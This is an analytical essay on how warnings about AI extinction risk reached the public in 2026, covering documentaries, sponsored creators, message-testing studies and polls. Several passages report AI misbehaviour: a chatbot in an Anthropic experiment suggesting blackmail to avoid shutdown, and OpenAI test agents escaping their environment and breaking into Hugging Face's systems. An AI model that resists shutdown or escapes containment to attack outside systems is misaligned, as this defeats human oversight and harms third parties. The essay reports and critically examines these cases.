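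Random variation probably doesn't explain a split of 29 to 6, which is far more lopsided than the result of Grace and Young's poll. The actual cause is less clear because, without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of Soares's manner, the mood in the room or answering the same question twice in about an hour. Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence suggests that people really updated their beliefs. But people who had gone along with a persuasive speaker might also feel more confident, if only briefly, and nobody asked them again later.

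The audience was unusual even before the talk. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave or ignore the second survey, the matched answers would exaggerate the talk's effect.

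Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the small groups and the social pressure people may have felt after the talk. They do not list as limitations the lack of a control group, the lack of follow-up, or Soares's roles as speaker and co-author of both the book and the study. The answers were anonymous, which helps, but he had an interest in the result. A more independent team could have offered the seats by lottery, asked the same questions of those who missed out, and surveyed everyone again a month later.

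## Film, video creators and real incidents in 2026

Few people will read a 60,000-word book about superintelligence, but in 2026 others heard its warning from a cinema documentary, YouTube and TikTok creators whom campaigners had paid or trained, or news of an AI system that had broken out of a test.

### Two documentaries from Sundance

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Co-director Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, appears in the film as an anxious father-to-be who wants to know what kind of world his son will live in. He and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, interviewed more than 40 people, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026). Roher said he was standing in for the "pea-brain regular person" trying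 to work out what is going on.

Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* divides the film into three parts. Roher first listens to people who expect disaster, including Tristan Harris, who suggests this may be a bad time to have a child. After his wife asks him to find some hope, Roher talks to optimists who expect AI to end poverty and disease. Finally, he questions the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, identify another group of interviewees, who help Roher find a position between the extremes. They noticed that many of the clips in that part come from interviews the audience has already seen, so his move from despair to a middle position is partly a product of the editing.

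In August 2026, Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* counted 88% of 56 reviews as favourable, but the average mark was closer to seven out of ten. Critics disagreed most about the film's even-handedness. Screen Daily (2026) called the film "toothless" because Roher accepts whatever his speakers tell him, while ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* (2026) defended his approach as a reflection of real uncertainty. The *New York Times* found the film often interesting but more confusing than clarifying, according to the Greek site LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*.

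The film gave both sides time, but Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the pessimists more realistic, since most of their scenarios involve companies putting profit before safety, and thought the people promising an end to scarcity sounded naive. This is one reviewer's reaction, but it differs from the result of Grace and Young's small poll, in which people who read objections to a warning became less worried. Those objections answered the warning directly, whereas a viewer can believe the promise that AI will cure diseases and still accept the argument that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

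*Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the same festival, uses archive film and interviews with about three dozen experts to trace AI back to the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and to the early history of statistics. Several founders of statistics believed in eugenics, the project of breeding "better" people. The film also covers the environmental damage caused by current AI systems and the poor treatment of the workers behind them. Its director, Valerie Veatch, started work on it after OpenAI invited her and other artists to try its video generator. She was horrified by the racist and sexist results and by the company's lack of interest in them.

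Muldowney and Bender much prefer *Ghost in the Machine*. They accuse *The AI Doc* of spreading hype from people who fear AI and from people who sell it, and they cite claims that Roher left unchallenged, such as one speaker's statement that AI can uncover the patterns of "the entire universe". Bender is not a neutral judge, since she appears in both films and co-wrote *The AI Con*, which makes the same case against hype. But the complaint about unchallenged claims is easy to check and looks fair. The history is harder to use as an argument about the present. It can explain why some people in the field think about intelligence the way they do, but a method with ugly origins may still work, and a machine built with it may still be dangerous.

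A third documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, followed at the Tribeca Festival in June. Weitzman (2026), reviewing it for TheWrap, warned readers not to trust the title and called the film ominous.

### How many people saw the film

Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change. His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, uses the film to recruit. Its web page for people who have just watched the film, also titled *The AI Doc*, offers a discussion guide, a list of seven principles and an invitation to join a "Human Movement".

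The film did poorly in cinemas. It took $646,020 in 786 cinemas on its opening weekend and $1,271,825 in total (The Numbers, *The AI Doc*). The opening averaged about $822 per cinema, or about 68 people at an assumed $12 a ticket. At the same price, the total comes to about 106,000 people. *Melania*, a documentary about the president's wife, had opened two months earlier at about $7 million, but Fortune (2026) reported that this was the best opening for any documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films.

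Ticket sales don't count people who watched *The AI Doc* later on the streaming service Peacock or saw only the trailer. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That is more than fifty times the estimated number of tickets sold, although one person can account for several views. Most people who encountered the film may therefore have seen only the two-minute trailer, which is too short to show Roher's careful alternation between fear and hope.

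### Paying video creators

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has a YouTube channel whose videos received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The group also paid established creators to cover the subject. One of these videos got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the popular science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

| ControlAI's videos | Views | Compared with its own channel |
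|---|---|---|
| Everything on its own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 | |
| One paid collaboration | 1.6 million | About 200 times |
| One sponsored episode of *SciShow* | 1.8 million | About 225 times |

The comparison shows how much an existing audience matters. It doesn't show that creators explain the danger better, because *SciShow* attracts large numbers of viewers whatever the topic. Judging whether the money was well spent would require knowing what ControlAI paid and whether anyone changed their mind.

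Other groups train creators as well as paying them. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made during the fellowship dealt with AI's effects on society. The fellows included former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about novels. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok mainly about AI and work, said that about 70% of her audience are women, and that many of her viewers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

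At the fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, described his video about an Anthropic experiment. In the experiment, a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views.

This compares a single video before and after its title changed. YouTube might have begun recommending it that week for some other reason, and a creator with a good story has little incentive to look for other explanations. Even if the new title caused the whole increase, clicks are a poor measure of what viewers believed after watching. Spartz's experience is still evidence that the word "murder" doesn't frighten viewers away, which is relevant to a claim other campaigners make about death.

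Payment complicates this because viewers tend to trust creators as independent guides. A label can tell them who paid for a sponsored episode, but it works less well for a fellowship whose condition covered most of a creator's output for two months, since no single video was exactly an advertisement. Viewers would be better informed if creators also said whether the funder had chosen the topic, supplied the facts or approved the script, which matters more than the payment itself. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, took ControlAI's money and says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He has also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

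Nobody has yet published a test of whether disclosing the sponsor makes these videos less persuasive. Researchers could easily run one by showing the same video to two random groups and naming the sponsor to only one of them. Roush and Sood found that a party's name changes how people rate economic figures, which suggests that a sponsor's name could matter too.

The campaigners' opponents also have money. Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump have backed political funds that call the safety groups "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complains that money on both sides has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint applies the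 distraction hypothesis to institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual readers don't test.

After someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others blamed the doomers' rhetoric. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Experiments have found that dystopian fiction can make people more willing to justify violence, so the accusation is not absurd. But those experiments measured opinions on a questionnaire, and we cannot tell from one person's reading why he acted or whether he would have done so without it.

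### The case for concrete harms

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think campaigners should mostly stop talking about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise them to talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write as campaigners looking for a message that works. They expect anger about everyday harm to lead to general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that politicians might stop at a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots.

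Their case rests on three psychological barriers, which they infer from research on other subjects. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of these barriers affects how people respond to AI warnings.

Trippenbach and colleagues discuss fear of death at greater length than any other barrier. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die cling to what they already believe and push the reminder away. The researchers conclude that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

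Much of the evidence points the other way. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction strengthened belief in the danger. The audience for Soares's talk at Harvard became more worried, although it was unusually interested. Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples are also about death. They report that the public responded strongly to news of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and they cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success. They point out that viewers in 1983 could draw on memories of bombed cities. That helps explain why the film felt real, but not why viewers didn't push away the thought of dying.

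The barrier of exponential growth is the mistake Kurzweil illustrated with lily pads, which is to expect steady growth from something that keeps doubling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the length of task an AI can do goes from one hour to two in six months. Someone who expects steady growth will predict seven hours after three years, but doubling every six months gives 64 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think people who make this mistake find *AI 2027* unrealistic and ignore it.

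Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people underestimate exponential growth, but how much this matters here is less certain. Kurzweil's critics rejected his timetable because they doubted that the doubling would continue, which is a judgement about technology rather than an arithmetic error. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument gives no date, so readers can follow it without an intuition for exponential growth. Getting the forecast right also may not change how people feel about it, since Brauner and colleagues found no significant link between perceived likelihood and overall value.

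The remaining barrier is that nobody has lived through a takeover by machines, whereas most people have had a job or know a child. People remember information better when they can connect it with themselves. This explanation is the most plausible of the three, but it rests on a finding about memory, and people may remember a message without acting on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and they tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

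### Ranking eighteen messages

To support their advice, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. On average, each person saw each message between three and four times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it was the lowest theme "across all demographics".

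The results do not fit the psychological explanations very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, even though such weapons also threaten mass death. Messages about children came second among people who have none. People over 65 with grown-up children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, though many of these older people must have retired. They may have been thinking of their families, but that would mean a message can succeed without being about the reader, and extinction would affect families too.

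This method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message would have persuaded people. No one in the test signed a petition, and there was no comparison with people who saw no message. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme, and one strange message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

The test is reasonable evidence that a campaigner who has only one sentence should use it to talk about jobs, at least in America in 2025. It gives little support to the stronger claim that warnings about extinction are useless or harmful.

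### Messages against no message

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups in which people turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. A FrameWorks Institute pilot study of definitions showed that wording can make AI seem less conscious. The institute also ran three large experiments. A survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 compared articles about AI's benefits with articles about its risks.

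| Test | Sponsor | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science Communication* experiment | Georgia State University | 3,165 US adults, May 2024 | Hopeful article, worrying article or only a definition | Both articles changed opinions, the worrying one more |
| FrameWorks | FrameWorks and unnamed project partners | 7,867 US adults, July 2022 to March 2023 | Messages about bias against no message | Some messages improved understanding of bias |
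| Engagious | No client named | Conservative and liberal men and women, number not given, July and August 2026 | Warnings from company heads, then a real incident | The script with the incident was more persuasive |

In the *Science Communication* experiment, all participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Others read an article of the same length on how AI would harm these same areas, for instance because pupils would no longer learn to write. Participants answered all questions on scales from 1 to 7.

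| Change compared with people who read only the definition | Hopeful article | Worrying article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health, safety, education and life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

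A drop of 0.67 is about 11% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. When Bingaman and colleagues tried a single frightening sentence, the drop in support was about 2% of their scale and could have been chance. A full article with several examples evidently does much more than a sentence, which is bad news for anyone who wants to judge the influence of books from experiments with a few words. (The identical figures for two of the questions are possible, though they may be a copying error.)

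The design could have exaggerated the effects, because the researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the comparison group had no article to skim. That group ended up with 1,330 people, and the other two with 829 and 877. If impatient readers hold different opinions about AI, the three groups were no longer quite alike. The worrying article was about everyday harms, and the experiment didn't compare it with one about extinction, so the results are consistent with Trippenbach and colleagues' advice but don't test it.

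Readers of the worrying article became much less favourable towards AI but only slightly more supportive of regulation. Many may have supported regulation already, leaving little room for an increase. Others may dislike AI but not trust the government to control it.

FrameWorks published its advice in 2026, but its experiments ended in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, when few Americans had used a chatbot. Participants read a short message or none and then answered questions. A message explaining that AI works on data that people produce, which contains their prejudices, made participants less likely to think its results were unbiased. A message describing all the people who choose data, write programs and interpret results made them less likely to think AI needs no humans. The second round compared twelve messages with no message on five groups of questions, a total of 60 comparisons,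 so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

None of these messages mentioned extinction. The FrameWorks Institute bases its claims about fear of a takeover on focus groups with 36 people and on interviews before and after a message. Some participants who had thought that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". FrameWorks recommends this wording because it moves the conversation away from dystopias and towards things people can change.

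It may well do so, but it is a poor reason to feel reassured, since Bostrom's paperclip machine needs no awareness either.

### A real incident in the script

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Engagious, an American research company, happened to be testing messages about AI risk at the time, with a first round on 28 and 29 July. The script moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to possible catastrophes. It quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as a reason to take the catastrophes seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

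By the second round, on 13 and 20 August, much more was known about the break-in, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped treating the future dangers as scaremongering.

This suggests that people may find an event easier to believe than a forecast. One reason is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the same idea when they recommend stories of actual harm. People also don't have to imagine the details of a real event, although the imagination gap suggests that they can already picture bad AI futures easily.

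But the two rounds differed in several ways. Engagious removed the executives as well as adding the incident. In Seismic's 2025 survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did, so listeners might have preferred any script that left out Musk and Altman. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. And the new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have forestalled that objection. The summary gives no scores or number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was or whether it was more than a chance result of who took part.

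The admission about science fiction also led participants in the second round to bring up *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious takes this as a sign that films gave them a familiar reference point. Because the script had just mentioned Hollywood, these references are weak evidence that the incident itself reminded people of films. They do suggest that a comparison with fiction need not make a warning seem ridiculous, although campaigners often fear it will. When paired with a real event, a film may help people understand the warning.

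A better experiment would randomly give people one of four short texts. Two would describe the break-in, and two would forecast something similar in equally vivid detail. One text in each pair would quote an AI executive. Researchers could then separate the effect of a real event from the effect of the speaker, and a second survey a month later would show whether either effect lasted. With 1,000 people in each group, and half of them worried, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 2.2 percentage points, small enough to detect a moderate effect.

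Even if such an experiment found that the incident persuades viewers, the incident would not be good evidence for every claim in the script. It shows that AI agents can get past their makers' barriers and attack an outside target without anyone ordering it, so people who said this could never happen were wrong. But the argument for extinction also requires that such agents become far more capable than people and want resources people need to live, and the incident shows neither. Forecasters can also use events selectively. The blackmail in Anthropic's experiment is a documented result, but Anthropic had set up the situation as a test, and a viewer who sees only the word "murder" in a title may not learn that.

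In Engagious's first round, participants supported six specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of Americans in general, campaigners may not need to convince them that AI could kill everyone to win support for rules. They would still need to convince them of this to win support for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which was not among the six measures.

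### Polls and their trends

Polls from 2025 show widespread worry, but about many different things. The table gives figures that Trippenbach and colleagues report from two of these polls. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in June in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed Americans.

| Poll | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | AI will benefit humanity | 31% confident |
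| Seismic | AI's effect on jobs and employment | 57% concerned |
| Seismic | AI's effect on relationships | 60% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI will permanently put too many people out of work | 71% concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI could stir up political chaos | 77% worried |

The two polls differ too much to show that worry about jobs rose from 57% to 71%, or that Americans worry more than Europeans. One poll covered five countries and the other covered only one. The Reuters/Ipsos question also described a definite harm, using the words "permanently" and "too many", while the other poll asked about an effect on jobs, which could be good or bad.

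None of these questions is about superintelligence or extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues say that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, as many as worry about jobs or relationships in Seismic's survey. But Seismic also says the public ranks existential risk below jobs and relationships. Both results can be true, because someone who is concerned about everything on a list must still rank something last. When people rank AI among the world's problems without prompting, they place it below war, climate change and unemployment.

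Answers about regulation are just as sensitive to wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most Americans support government rules for AI. In Engagious's groups, conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce anything properly. A pollster could therefore find more support among the same people by naming a measure than by asking about regulation in general.

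Polls can show a trend only if they repeat a question in the same words to similar samples. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control is "holding steady", but they cite a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey from 2025. Two polls with different questions and populations could both find results near 60% even if opinion in each country had changed a lot. The AIMS survey repeats its question about sentient AI, but that question is about consciousness, not danger.

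Brookings, an American think tank, says that opinion of AI has turned starkly negative over the past year, far more so in the United States than in other countries. That shift may be real, but Americans were already more pessimistic than optimistic in March 2024, when 42% told YouGov they expected AI to have negative effects on society and 27% expected positive ones.

Campaigners and their opponents both have reasons to claim credit or assign blame for a change like this. The cinema release of *The AI Doc* is unlikely to have caused much of it. Its 106,000 tickets equal about 0.04% of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. Even if every viewer had arrived unworried and left worried, the share of adults who were worried would have risen by only 0.04 percentage points. The sponsored episode of *SciShow* could have had a larger effect. If all 1.8 million views came from different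 American adults and one in five became worried, that share would rise by about 0.14 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it would not detect either change.

Films and videos can also influence people indirectly, through news coverage and conversation, so these sums don't set an upper limit on their effect. But finding that effect in a national trend would require separating it from the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. Americans were hearing about lost jobs, new data centres, chatbots and suicide, an election campaign in which AI companies were spending heavily, and the break-in at Hugging Face. Many had started using AI at work, and some will have formed their opinion there.
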